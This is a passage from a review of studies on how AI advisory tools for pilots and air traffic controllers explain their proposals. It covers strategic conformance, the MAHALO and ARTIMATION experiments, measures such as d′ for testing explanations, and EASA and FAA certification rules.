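Pilots decided quickly when the cooperative assistant gave them only one route. Hentati and colleagues suspected that some accepted it because it was good enough, even if not the best for them. A short decision time can therefore mean either that a pilot understood the proposal or that the pilot had no other route to compare it with.

The pilots liked managing a flight by its goals and understood passenger comfort and profitability, but they had trouble with "pilot cognitive comfort". This goal might mean fewer radio calls, an easier approach or a familiar airport, so two pilots could rank it first for different reasons. Hentati and colleagues suggested training, but the designers may need to replace the goal with something more concrete, because a shared language only works if both sides mean the same thing by its words.

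The designers look for such problems by treating the pilot and the assistant as one system and analysing how communication between them could become hazardous (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance*, 2026). They wrote this concept paper in 2024, when they were still planning a more realistic trial, so it adds no newer results from pilots despite its publication in July 2026. The project's list of deliverables, CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, includes a second validation report on the final concepts.

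### Newer assistants and language models

In the largest of the newer cockpit trials, held in autumn 2025, the German Aerospace Center tested AIR-DA, a digital assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing, with 21 commercial pilots (DLR, 2025). The assistant follows the radio conversation during taxi and takeoff and helps the pilot with air traffic control's instructions. It supports decisions in cruise and later helps prepare the landing. Each pilot faced three situations with the assistant and three without, while researchers tracked the pilots' eye movements and recorded their decisions, workload and situation awareness.

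One of DLR's questions was how much pilots need to know about the AI before they trust it. In November 2025 the researchers were still analysing the data. They recorded the pilots' decisions as well as their opinions, so they may be able to show whether trust is linked to good decisions, provided that the assistant was sometimes wrong.

Another European project, SafeTEAM, worked on the last minutes before landing. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) describe simulator exercises in Munich in which several airline pilots used an assistant for stabilised approaches, in which the aircraft is on its path at the right speed in good time. These pilots have much less time to read an explanation than a crew choosing an airport in cruise.

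*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested guidance generated by a language model on eight pilots, both novices and experts, in a virtual-reality cockpit. It compared guidance that adapted to the pilot with guidance whose form varied at random, and with a plain checklist that only corrected errors. The experiment tested ways to deliver an instruction, and none of the three conditions isolated the effect of giving a reason.

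*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested language models without pilots. It had the models carry out emergency procedures in a software cockpit and compared their actions with the aircraft's handbook. The models sometimes left out steps when they repeated a task, or followed general flying knowledge where the aircraft required something different. An explanation based on the same general knowledge could sound right to a pilot new to the aircraft, so a cockpit assistant would need to cite the handbook step it was following.

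## Experiments with air traffic controllers

A conflict between two aircraft usually has several safe solutions. The controller can turn either aircraft left or right, or change its level, and experienced controllers often disagree about which solution is best. A conflict resolution advisory, which is a tool's proposal for keeping two aircraft apart, can therefore be safe and still look wrong to the controller who has to approve it. One remedy is to explain the advisory, and another is to have the tool solve the conflict as that particular controller would, which leaves less to explain. Researchers use the term *strategic conformance* for this match between how a tool and its user solve a problem.

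### Controllers judging their own solutions

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) tested whether controllers are more willing to accept advice that matches their own solutions. The test needed a tool that imitated each controller perfectly, but none existed, so Westin used recordings of the controllers' own solutions. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand, using only turns and speed changes, in two-minute scenarios that ran at four times normal speed. Each conflict appeared four times, with the traffic picture rotated and the waypoints renamed so that nobody would recognise it.

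In the fourth week, the same controllers worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict. The other half replayed the solution of a colleague who had solved it differently, for instance by turning the other aircraft. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. The screen showed the proposed heading or speed on a simplified solution-space diagram but gave no reason for it.

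| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Both differences were statistically significant, and the controllers said afterwards that they hadn't recognised their own work. They approved familiar solutions more often and more quickly without being given a reason, so familiarity seems to partly substitute for an explanation.

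The match may not explain the whole difference, however, because popular solutions appear more often among the "own" advisories and unpopular ones among the colleagues'. Suppose 12 of the 16 controllers turn aircraft A and four turn aircraft B. "Turn A" is then the own solution for 12 controllers and the colleague's solution for four, and "turn B" is the reverse. If all the controllers thought "turn A" was better, and accepted it 80% of the time and "turn B" 50% of the time regardless of whose solution it was, they would accept 72.5% of their own solutions and 57.5% of their colleagues'. These invented figures are close to the real ones. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of his conflicts favoured some solutions over others.

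Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in heavy traffic but 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suspects that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. This did no harm in the experiment, because he had told them that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way. The experiment therefore did not test whether a controller would catch an unsafe advisory that looked familiar. Westin warns that a system designed to match its user can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how well it performs.

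### Why controllers rejected themselves

Controllers turned down a quarter of their own solutions. Westin then ran three smaller follow-up studies to test whether the controllers distrusted automation, whether the display was too hard to understand, and whether they were inconsistent.

To test for distrust, he gave five experienced controllers advisories labelled as coming either from a colleague or from a machine. On questionnaires they preferred the human adviser, but the label made no clear difference to what they did in the simulation. With five people, a modest bias could easily have gone unnoticed.

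In the study of the display, nine trainees used two versions of the solution-space diagram. One showed only which headings were blocked at the aircraft's present speed, while the other showed more about how each blocked area related to the other aircraft. The trainees understood the fuller diagram better, and with both versions they accepted their own solutions slightly more often than other people's. But they also began to use speed more to solve conflicts when they had the fuller diagram. Westin had recorded their own solutions with the simpler diagram, so some of the replayed solutions may no longer have matched what they would have done. Any experiment on explanations can have this problem, since people who learn more about a situation may change their minds about it.

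When controllers solved the same conflict on different occasions, they were consistent about the general plan, such as whether to pass one aircraft in front of or behind the other and whether to move one aircraft or both, but not about the direction of the turn or the exact heading. A replay could therefore have the right plan and still differ from what the controller wanted that day. This suggests that designers should include the plan in the explanation. Controllers are more likely to recognise "A passes behind B" than "turn right 15 degrees", a detail that the same controller might choose differently next week.

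### MAHALO: matching or explaining

The European project MAHALO compared the two remedies directly and replaced the recordings with software. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They could analyse data from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. These controllers had more experience than the Shannon group, averaging 21 years in Italy and 16 in Sweden.

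Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six scenarios repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a software agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a turn whenever two aircraft were in conflict. The proposals came from three kinds of model:

- A personal model copied the individual controller's habits.
- A group model learned from the solutions of many controllers.
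- An optimised model ignored the controllers' habits and looked for a small detour that kept the aircraft apart.

The display also had three versions. The simplest showed only a line for the new heading. The second added the solution-space diagram, and the third also added text that explained the solution and gave the software's target distance between the two aircraft at their closest point. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two scenarios, one with aircraft crossing at 68 degrees and one at 134 degrees. They could accept an advisory, alter the heading or change the level instead. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advisory and move the other aircraft.

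If matching worked reliably, the personal advisories should have come out on top each time. The controllers' ratings of how far they agreed with the advice did not follow that pattern:

| Simulation | Crossing angle | Advisories with higher agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 68° | Optimised, over both others |
| Italy | 134° | No overall difference |
| Sweden | 68° | Personal and optimised, over group |
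| Sweden | 134° | Personal and group, over optimised |

One reason is that the personal models didn't capture individual controllers' styles well. There was too little data to train them, so the researchers built them by looking for patterns in each controller's six solutions to a conflict. Only a few controllers had solved it the same way each time. In the Italian 68-degree scenario, controllers with the plainest display rated the optimised advisory as *more* like their own solution than the personal one. That result doesn't count against matching, because the personal advisory hadn't matched how those controllers solved the conflict.

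The Italian and Swedish controllers also judged quite different advice, although both models were called "optimised". In Italy the target separation between the aircraft was 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles, depending on the scenario, and the advice appeared 20 seconds into the run. In Sweden the target was more than 10 miles, and the advice appeared after more than a minute and a half. The minimum is 5 miles, so a controller might well regard the detour needed for a 10-mile gap as wasteful.

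### Why more explanation did not raise agreement

The fuller displays had no significant overall effect on any measure, but the trend was towards a less favourable response, the opposite of what Westin and colleagues had expected.

The explanation probably had little to add. Each run contained a single conflict between two aircraft at the same level, and each controller saw the same two conflicts nine times. Many of them already felt they understood the advice. In Sweden, when the screen showed only a line, the middle half of the ratings for personal advisories lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale, which left little room for a text to raise them. A conflict among five aircraft, or an advisory based on traffic outside the sector, would have been a harder test.

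The researchers' explanation is that the text showed controllers the target distance, and those who disagreed with it changed it. They divided the controllers into those who usually left about as much space as the optimised model and those whose habits were further from it. In the Italian 134-degree scenario with the fullest display, the typical controller in the closer group did not change the planned distance, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.6 miles.

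This is a sensible use of an explanation, similar to a pilot hearing the target speed and asking for a different one. But the evidence for it is weak. Seven measures, three displays, two scenarios and two countries gave 84 possible comparisons between the groups, of which 11 were significant at the 5% level. About four would be significant by chance. One of the 11 was also in the opposite direction, with the further group agreeing more with the advice when using the plainest display in the Italian 68-degree scenario.

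### The MAHALO guidelines

The project turned these results into design guidelines, which Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) set out in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*. They call a tool "confusing AI" if it does the right thing for reasons the controller doesn't understand. They conclude that the results favour this kind of tool, which combines a close match with little transparency. In their view, controllers don't need transparency as long as the system does the right thing.

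Controllers still have to judge whether the software is doing the right thing, and a match with their own habits doesn't establish that. If a controller tends to leave turns until late and the software learns to do the same, that controller is the person least likely to question its advice. Every advisory in MAHALO was meant to solve its conflict, so the experiment didn't test whether a close match makes bad advice harder to spot.

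The guidelines recommend that software look for the best solution rather than just imitate the controller, take the controller's preferences into account where it can, and explain itself when it departs from them. According to the guidelines, an explanation is most needed when the software and the controller disagree and the controller can't see why. When time is short, they suggest that stating the resulting distance between the aircraft is enough, in line with Chen and colleagues' suggestion.

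Software that explains its proposals only when the controller disagrees must be able to detect disagreement. It could try to predict disagreement from the controller's past choices, but this would probably be hard, given how weak the personal models were. The software wouldn't have to guess if controllers could ask "why did you propose that?", but they would have to notice something to ask about.

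The guidelines also recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do, whereas several of the German airline pilots wanted it afterwards. Early advice is easier to accept because the controller doesn't yet have a competing plan, but for the same reason the controller checks it less thoroughly.

### Heat maps and storyboards

Another European project, ARTIMATION, kept the advice the same and compared ways of presenting it. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, a program that generates many sets of possible flight paths, keeps mostly the best, and mixes and alters them to produce better ones. It scores each set on how long any conflicts last, how long the paths are and how many instructions the controller would have to give. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, describe three displays that they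 tried with nine controllers:

- The "black box" showed only the chosen solution. It drew the new paths, placed the instructions along them in order, and gave the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added what the algorithm had explored. Green areas showed where an aircraft could safely go, and red areas showed where it would come too close to another.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step. It could also include a less efficient alternative, and what to do if the controller did not act at once.

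Fennedy and colleagues report that the controllers preferred the black box to the heat map and storyboard. The black box hid the algorithm but showed the plan, the order of the instructions and the resulting distance, which are most of what a controller needs to check a solution. The preference therefore does not show that explanation failed, because the heat map and storyboard were compared with a display that already gave controllers operationally relevant information.

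The heat map also takes some skill to read. A controller can use it to check whether an aircraft could turn left instead, because a green area on the left means that the algorithm found safe paths there. Where green and red overlap, however, the aircraft can pass only if another aircraft turns far enough. A controller who missed that condition could approve the first aircraft's path without the other aircraft's turn. Blank areas are also ambiguous, because the algorithm may never have explored them.

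ARTIMATION also tested explanations of predicted take-off delays. Controllers saw bar charts of the factors that lengthened or shortened a delay, calculated by three methods, one of them based on Shapley values. Fennedy and colleagues report that the controllers preferred one of the charts but criticised all three because the factors shown had no clear operational relevance.

### Experts, students and brain activity

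*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) describes a later ARTIMATION experiment on whether experience changes what people want. The researchers compared the black box with the heat map at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. They tested 11 experts, mostly instructors, with an average of 15 years' operational experience, and 10 students who had almost finished their training.

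The participants wore a headset that recorded the brain's electrical activity. When people work harder mentally, slow theta waves at the front of the head tend to strengthen and alpha waves further back tend to weaken, so the researchers used the ratio of the two to measure workload. They also used questionnaires and interviews.

| Measure | Heat map compared with black box | Students compared with experts |
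|---|---|---|
| Workload, from brain activity | Lower (p = 0.034) | No significant difference |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher (p = 0.048) | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Expected effect on own work | No significant difference | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Acceptance, from brain activity | No significant difference (p = 0.070) | No significant difference (p = 0.094) |

Cartocci and colleagues conclude that the heat map reduced workload and made people more willing to use the tool, whatever their experience. Both results are only just significant at the usual 5% level. A cautious analyst testing four measures would require a p-value below about 0.0125, and neither result has one that low. The workload effect was also small, accounting for under 2% of the total variation in the measurements. Cartocci and colleagues call the results exploratory.

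It also isn't clear that a lower workload is an improvement. The heat map may have made the solution easier to understand, or it may have led people to check it less, as NASA's pilots did when the planner gave them a probability. Brain activity alone can't show which happened, and the published analysis doesn't report whether participants could spot a poor solution. Fennedy and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment with controllers in which explanations influenced brain activity and trust, but there was no evidence that they made the system easier to understand.

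Whether participants were students or experts accounted for about 25% of the variation in willingness to use the tool, compared with 7% for the choice of display. There was no statistical evidence that the heat map affected the two groups differently, but 21 participants are too few to rule it out. In the interviews, students generally liked the heat map for its clarity, while the experts ended up favouring the black box. The experts worried that the heat map would clutter the screen, hide important information and hold their attention while something else went wrong.

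Some of the experts' objections were about the algorithm rather than the display. They said that it missed considerations they used themselves, such as spreading delays fairly over several flights. A heat map of everything the algorithm explored can't make up for that omission. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which combines the lessons of ARTIMATION and MAHALO, notes in one recommendation that users rejected some valid solutions simply because these didn't match their own strategy.

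Some participants, especially students, also began to doubt themselves when the tool's proposal differed from their own. An explanation that makes the tool more persuasive would help experts, who can reject a reasonable solution because it is unfamiliar, but it would harm students, who can drop a good solution because the tool proposes something else.

Participants thought the heat map suited training and planning better than live traffic, because those settings leave more time to study it. They saw little use for the tool in simple conflicts between two aircraft but more in conflicts among several. Most of the experts had worked en route, where controllers have minutes to look ahead. Cartocci and colleagues expect tower controllers, who have to act at once, to need a much shorter explanation.

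TAPAS, a third European project, built prototypes for resolving conflicts and for managing traffic flow (matching the number of flights to airspace capacity in advance). It reported when and how a system should give explanations for controllers to accept and trust it. But its evidence of acceptance is weak. According to Fennedy and colleagues, the project checked its prototypes against a usability checklist and did not focus on comparing different explanations. Controllers may approve of a prototype because of its explanations, its advice or its layout, and a checklist can't show which.

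### When controllers want a reason

Fennedy and colleagues thought that projects like these should have found out whether controllers wanted explanations before designing them. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, with an average of about eight years' experience. In sessions of two to three and a half hours, they asked each controller to imagine a busy sector where an AI system had detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing the level of another. They then went through 11 purposes an explanation might serve and asked whether the controller would need an explanation for each.

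| Situation | Controllers who needed an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Telling a supervisor why the choice was safest | 7 of 8 |
| Getting different advice for similar conflicts | 6 of 8 |
| Learning new strategies from the AI | 6 of 8 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 of 8 |
| Doubting a system they had little experience with | 1 of 8, and 2 on request |
| Agreeing with the advice | None, and 1 on request |

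The demand for explanations was highest for work that controllers do after the event. But when the researchers asked them to rank the purposes of explanations, they put safety at the top and reports and talking to supervisors at the bottom. The differences in ranking weren't statistically significant, which is unsurprising with eight people. The strongest result in the study concerns paperwork. An explanation for a report can be long and detailed and can arrive late, so this result is of little help in designing the short message that a controller needs while two aircraft are converging.

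Two controllers remarked that AI could write a report in a way that protected them. This is understandable because controllers answer for their decisions, but it conflicts with faithfulness. An investigator needs to know why the system proposed the turn and why the controller accepted it, and a report written to protect someone may leave out either reason.

During live work, controllers mostly saw no need for an explanation when they agreed with the advice. One said he would already have an idea of the reason. This supports the case for strategic conformance, but it has the same weakness, since a controller and a machine can agree and both be wrong. If both have overlooked a third aircraft, the advice won't prompt the controller to look for it. A display of the traffic that the system took into account would give the controller a chance to notice the missing aircraft even when the advice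 seems fine.

The controllers differed on whether they wanted an explanation when they disagreed with an advisory. Some said that once they had rejected an advisory, they had no use for its reasons and no time to study them. Others thought the system might have detected something they had missed, and one said that explanations "could completely change" his decisions. Both positions make sense, because a controller who already has a safe plan can leave the reason for later, but one who hasn't noticed an aircraft needs to know about it immediately. The advisory itself could name the other aircraft, with the rest of the explanation available on request.

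The controllers also doubted that explanations would persuade them to accept a system they distrusted. Five of the eight saw no need for an explanation in that case, and one of them said that people who distrust a system will distrust its explanations too. They would presumably need to see the system perform well first.

The controllers wanted explanations as text or graphics, and one preferred these to speech because speech is easy to mishear. One suggested a "Why?" button that would bring up a short text or highlight the relevant traffic on the radar screen. Another said keywords were enough and proposed a message such as "Aircraft A heading 090 deconflicted with aircraft B heading 180". For later review, they wanted the explanation alongside a replay of the traffic, because a sentence about turning left means little if the reader can't see the traffic.

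Controllers stated all of these preferences about an imagined case, with no advisory to judge and no traffic to manage. Their opinions can also shift with the way researchers ask. In ARTIMATION, the experts favoured the black box in interviews, while the whole group leaned towards the heat map in questionnaires.

### Safe but unprofessional

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes sessions run by Project Bluebird researchers. Controllers watched a screen as two agents, Hawk and Falcon, ran a simulated sector, and said aloud what they thought of each decision. The researchers had chosen what to display after talking to controllers. The screen marked the aircraft that each agent had treated as relevant and listed recent clearances. Falcon's screen also showed its plans.

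The display let controllers find specific mistakes, as a good explanation should. One example was Hawk's caution over the 12-knot catch-up. Controllers found Hawk easier to follow than Falcon because it immediately showed which traffic mattered.

Understanding an agent did not make the controllers trust it. They often judged that the agents fell short of good professional practice even when the agents kept the aircraft apart. One controller called Hawk's needless steering of one aircraft "over controlling". The objection is partly about style, but each unnecessary instruction also takes up radio time, gives the crew another number they could mishear and leaves the controller with another aircraft to put back on course.

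Trust also fell as such lapses accumulated. One controller described building up an "increasing amount of negativity" towards an agent that repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Here the display helped controllers calibrate their reliance by lowering their trust, since it let them see a real weakness. But a controller who has become negative about an agent's style may also begin to reject its good advice.

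The controllers judged the agents by a standard they shared. They complained that a competent colleague wouldn't work the way Hawk did, rather than that Hawk worked differently from them personally. Strategic conformance, as Westin tested it, is the match with one person's habits. MAHALO's group model came closer to a shared standard, yet it did worst in one of the Swedish scenarios. It had learned from what controllers did in six scenarios, and for the Swedish trials it had learned from the Italians as well. Controllers' actions in a few conflicts are a poor substitute for the rules they use to judge each other's work, such as planning early and giving no more instructions than necessary. An engineer could write some of those rules directly into an agent, which could then cite them in its explanations.

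These findings are preliminary. The sessions were meant to help improve the displays, and the paper reports themes and quotations without counting how many controllers held each view. Thinking aloud may also have made the controllers more critical than they would be at work, because it encourages comments on everything. Because the agents were controlling the traffic, the controllers also had more time to study the relevant aircraft than they would when running a sector themselves.

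## How explanations are tested and approved

In most of the experiments with pilots and controllers, the software's advice was sound, so the results mainly show whether an explanation makes people more willing to accept good advice. A regulator also needs to know whether people who are given an explanation still reject bad advice.

### Why acceptance misleads

Suppose a tool gives controllers 100 advisories, 80 right and 20 wrong. One group sees only the advisories, and another group sees them with explanations. The figures in this example are invented.

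| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advisories accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advisories accepted | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Total accepted | 72% | 88% |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 12 = 76 | 72 + 4 = 76 |

Explanations raised acceptance of the tool's advisories from 72% to 88%, which its maker could truthfully advertise. But the controllers made no more correct decisions than before, because they accepted eight more right advisories and eight more wrong ones.

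The number of correct decisions can also be misleading. Because most of the advice is good, a controller who accepted all of it without looking would get 80 decisions right, more than either group.

It is more useful to compare how often people accept right and wrong advice. Without explanations, the controllers accept 80% of the right advisories and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations they accept 90% and 80%, so they barely distinguish between the two. Psychologists measure this ability with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

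d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of correct advisories the person accepts, F is the share of incorrect ones they accept, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell correct advice from incorrect advice. In the example, d′ falls from 1.09 to 0.44.

Whether the explanations do more harm than good depends on how serious each kind of error is. If accepting a wrong advisory is c times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the total harm is 8c + 16 without explanations and 16c + 8 with them, so the explanations increase the harm whenever c is greater than 1. In air traffic control it usually is, because a controller who rejects a good turn normally has time to find another, while a bad turn can bring two aircraft too close together.

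An explanation can also improve decisions without changing the acceptance rate, and a trial that measured only acceptance would not show that benefit. If the second group had accepted 70 right advisories and 2 wrong ones, acceptance would still be 72%, but correct decisions would rise to 88.

### What other measures can show

Comprehension time runs from the start of a message to the user's first correct answer about it. Without the answer, a pilot who ignored a message would seem to understand it faster than one who read it. The controllers in Westin's study responded a second faster to their own solutions, but that doesn't show whether they understood them faster or checked them less. Researchers should also measure comprehension while the pilot is doing other work, since a message that takes four seconds to understand at a desk may take much longer during a radio call.

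Researchers can test whether users can predict the automation's next action by pausing the simulator and asking them, as Feary and colleagues did with MD-11 pilots. It helps to ask about a change in conditions, such as what the speed will be once the air is smooth, because a pilot has to know the strategy to answer and can't just read the present target off a display. However, a pilot who predicts correctly may still not object to a bad plan. For example, a crew might correctly expect the automation to stay slow for an hour and see nothing wrong with that.

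As with ARTIMATION's heat map, lower workload may only mean that people are checking less, so researchers should also count the errors people catch. Trust ratings have a similar problem, which researchers can reduce by testing a reliable and an unreliable version of the same tool. A good explanation should widen the gap in trust between the two versions, because one that raises trust in both equally persuades people without helping them tell the two apart.

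How often users catch wrong advice is the measure most relevant to safety, but also the hardest to test. If a tool is wrong once in 1,000 advisories, a controller who sees 100 of them in a trial will probably see no errors. Researchers therefore have to plant errors, but if they plant too many, participants will start looking for them and catch more than they would at work.

### A simulator test of the turbulence message

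A test of the turbulence message could use two-pilot airline crews cruising at Mach 0.80. Half the crews would get the announcement "Slowing to Mach 0.76", and the other half would get the short explanation, "Turbulence: slowing to Mach 0.76 until smooth. Tell ATC." Each crew would fly several ordinary slowdowns and then, late in the session, one of the four faulty cases below.

| Case | What is wrong | What the crew should do |
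|---|---|---|
| Turbulence, slows to Mach 0.76 | Nothing | Keep the speed and tell ATC |
| Smooth air, slows because of a faulty sensor | There is no turbulence | Question or cancel the slowdown |
| Turbulence, but slows because of traffic ahead | Turbulence is not the cause | Look for another reason before speeding up |
| Turbulence, slows to Mach 0.67 | The speed is unsafe | Reject the speed |
| Turbulence, with Mach 0.80 assigned by ATC | The crew needs permission to slow down | Ask ATC first |

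A false reason could do harm in the traffic case. No crew can detect the error while the aircraft is shaking. When the air becomes smooth but the speed stays low, a crew who believed the message may assume the automation is stuck, set Mach 0.80 themselves and close in on the aircraft ahead. Crews given the bare announcement might do better because they have no false reason to act on.

The Mach 0.67 case tests whether giving a true reason makes a bad action more persuasive. The assigned-speed case tests whether "Tell ATC" is worse than giving no instruction.

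Researchers could check what the crew understood without pausing the simulator by having the controller in the exercise ask over the radio why the aircraft is slowing down. A crew who answered "turbulence" in smooth air would have repeated the automation's message without checking it.

The explanation would pass if more crews caught the faulty sensor, without more crews cancelling a proper slowdown or fewer rejecting Mach 0.67. It would also have to do no harm in the other two cases.

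This would take far more crews than most of the published experiments had. Suppose 50% of crews given the announcement and 80% of crews given the explanation would catch the faulty sensor. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 39 crews in each group for that case alone. The groups in Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiment had eight pilots each. Showing that the explanation is adequate by itself takes fewer crews. If all 29 crews in a test catch the fault, researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than a tenth of all crews would miss it.

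### The existing cockpit rule

Europe and the United States already have nearly identical rules about how understandable cockpit equipment must be. EASA adopted the European rule, CS 25.1302, in 2007, and the US rule, section 25.1302 of the Federal Aviation Regulations (FAR), has been in force since 2013. Both apply to equipment that pilots of large aeroplanes use from their seats, and both require the manufacturer to show that trained pilots can safely do their tasks with it.

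The rule requires the equipment to give the crew the information they need, clearly and in a form that suits the urgency of the task. The equipment's operationally relevant behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous" and must let the crew intervene. The official guidance distinguishes this behaviour, which the crew needs to know about to plan and operate, from the equipment's internal logic, most of which they don't need to know. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help the crew manage the errors they can be expected to make.

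The rule does not require the equipment to state a reason. If the manual and pilot training cover when the automation will slow down for turbulence, and the display shows "Slowing to Mach 0.76", the manufacturer could argue that this behavior is predictable and unambiguous. But if a faulty sensor triggered the slowdown in smooth air, the crew would still not know why the aircraft was slowing down.

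The rule also doesn't cover messages from an aircraft to controllers. It wouldn't have covered Autoland's incorrect broadcast about pilot incapacitation, even on an airliner, because the broadcast was meant for people on the ground. The designers of the 777's confusing autothrottle labels didn't have to meet the rule either, because regulators certified that aircraft in 1995.

Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, argues that some AI systems will calculate their advice in ways that pilots could not follow even with extensive theoretical training. Such a system would need an added layer of explanation, because without it pilots would have no basis for trusting the system and would reject its advice.

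### How EASA's levels change what users need

EASA's 2024 concept paper treats existing rules such as 25.1302 as sufficient only for the simplest AI. It divides its three levels of AI into six sub-levels, with different needs for explanation during operation:

| Level | What the AI does | What the user needs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the user perceive or analyse the situation | No more than with existing equipment |
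| 1B | Helps the user choose, for example between diversion airports | Enough to use the advice in making a decision |
| 2A | Does an agreed share of the work towards the user's goal | Enough to cooperate, including feedback on its decisions and actions |
| 2B | Shares a goal with the user and can revise the plan | Enough to negotiate and argue about the plan |
| 3A | Works independently, but a person can override it | Enough to override it when necessary |
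| 3B | Works with no end user | Nothing |

The turbulence system would be at Level 1B if it only suggested a speed, and at Level 2A if it changed the speed itself while the crew supervised.

The last row is too simple. EASA gives fully autonomous flights as an example of Level 3B, where nobody on board or on the ground operates the system. Such a flight might have no end user in EASA's sense, but a controller would still have to keep other traffic away from it, and would need it to announce where it was going and what might change its plan.

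These levels also apply only to AI. The 2024 paper covers machine learning, so it would apply to a turbulence system that had learned when to slow down but not to one that followed a single hand-written rule, even though both might show the crew the same message.

### The explainability objectives

Under objective EXP-10, a company should establish what explanation is needed for each output that matters to the user's task. The turbulence system should probably explain a drop to Mach 0.76, but it doesn't need to explain the cut in thrust that produces it, because any pilot expects a lower speed to require less thrust. This step keeps a system from explaining everything, but it depends on the company correctly predicting what will puzzle a crew.

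The suggested way to comply with EXP-11, on clear and unambiguous explanations, is to ensure that users perceive the explanation correctly, understand it in the context of their task, and can carry out the intended action. Measuring comprehension time and prediction could provide evidence of this. EXP-12, on relevance, calls for evidence that users can recognise an inappropriate action, so a company would have to include wrong advice in its tests.

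EXP-18 and EXP-19 concern the system's limits. A company has to define the system's *operational design domain*, the range of conditions the AI is designed for. Monitoring should check the AI's inputs for departures from that range and its outputs for low confidence. Under EXP-18, training and instructions should cover how users respond when this monitoring finds a problem. Under EXP-19, users should learn about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them.

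If the turbulence system had learned only from heavily loaded flights, it might choose a poor speed for a nearly empty aircraft. EXP-19 would call for a warning such as "Aircraft too light for automatic turbulence speed", and EXP-18 would call for a procedure, perhaps to set the published rough-air speed by hand. Together they come close to Pritchett's demand that automation should recognise its limits and ask for help, since the crew would be warned of the problem and trained to handle it.

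### What makes an explanation valid

Under EXP-17, the company should ensure "the validity of the specified explanation" for each output relevant to the task. EASA's 2024 paper doesn't suggest a way to comply, and the objective doesn't define validity. The term has at least three reasonable interpretations, and the turbulence message can be valid under one but not another.

- The reason produced the action. A faulty sensor passes, because the software really did slow down in response to its reading.
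- The reason is true of the world. The faulty sensor fails. A system that slows for traffic during real turbulence passes, although its message names the wrong cause.
- Competent users judge the reason to be sound. Both systems could pass if the users see only the message and the new speed.

Each interpretation needs its own test. A replay test can show whether turbulence caused the slowdown, and a comparison with an independent sensor can show whether the turbulence was real. Only the test of the third interpretation requires pilots or controllers.

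*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, which concerns the computer replica of British airspace, proposes that the evidence for EXP-17 should come from people's assessments of how well the AI agents plan, since planning is a key skill in controllers' basic training. The replica can display an agent's plans on the flight strips that controllers use to keep track of each aircraft. It can also log the agent's behaviour throughout a simulation so that assessors can check the record for deviations.

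An experienced assessor is well placed to judge whether a plan is sensible and whether the reason given for it would satisfy a colleague. But assessors can't tell from the strips whether the agent chose a turn for the reason it gave. Combining their assessments with replay tests would cover both questions.

### Kirwan's 165 requirements

Objectives like these leave design teams to work out what to check. Kirwan, who worked on the HAIKU project at EUROCONTROL, tried to make the task more specific with 165 human-factors requirements. They cover eight areas, from human-centred design to the readiness of the organisation that will use the system. This is more than a regulator would normally cover, because it includes staff competence and well-being.

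Kirwan wanted to write requirements for future AI assistants before accidents showed which ones were needed. He points out that the change to cockpits with computer screens initially led to a spate of accidents involving automation. He compared existing human-factors knowledge and requirements with what the assistants might do, and wrote new requirements to fill the gaps. He used designers' language and intended the requirements to be verifiable from evidence about how the system performs.

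To be testable, a principle needs a situation, an action, a time limit and a pass mark. For example, a team could turn the principle "the crew should understand the slowdown" into the check "in smooth air, at least 90% of crews question a turbulence slowdown within 60 seconds" (an invented example).

Kirwan applied the requirements to three HAIKU prototypes. One helps a pilot recover from a sudden shock by directing attention to the right instruments. Another helps a crew choose a new destination. The third does routine work for a controller at a remote tower and can take some actions unless the controller vetoes them. He concluded that the requirements could suit designs at different stages and levels of autonomy, and that the design teams found them acceptable.

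Kirwan asked the design teams whether the requirements gave them new ideas and convincing improvements. This is a sensible early test of a checklist, but like other measures of acceptance, it doesn't show that a design meeting all 165 requirements leads to fewer mistakes. To find that out, researchers would have to compare pilots or controllers using prototypes from before and after the changes, with some wrong advice included.

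### Which of these are rules

Only 25.1302 was a rule in force in October 2026. EXP-10 to EXP-19 come from the 2024 concept paper, which EASA described as not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". They can still affect a project, because EASA may refer to them in a Certification Review Item, a document it uses to settle specific questions during an approval.

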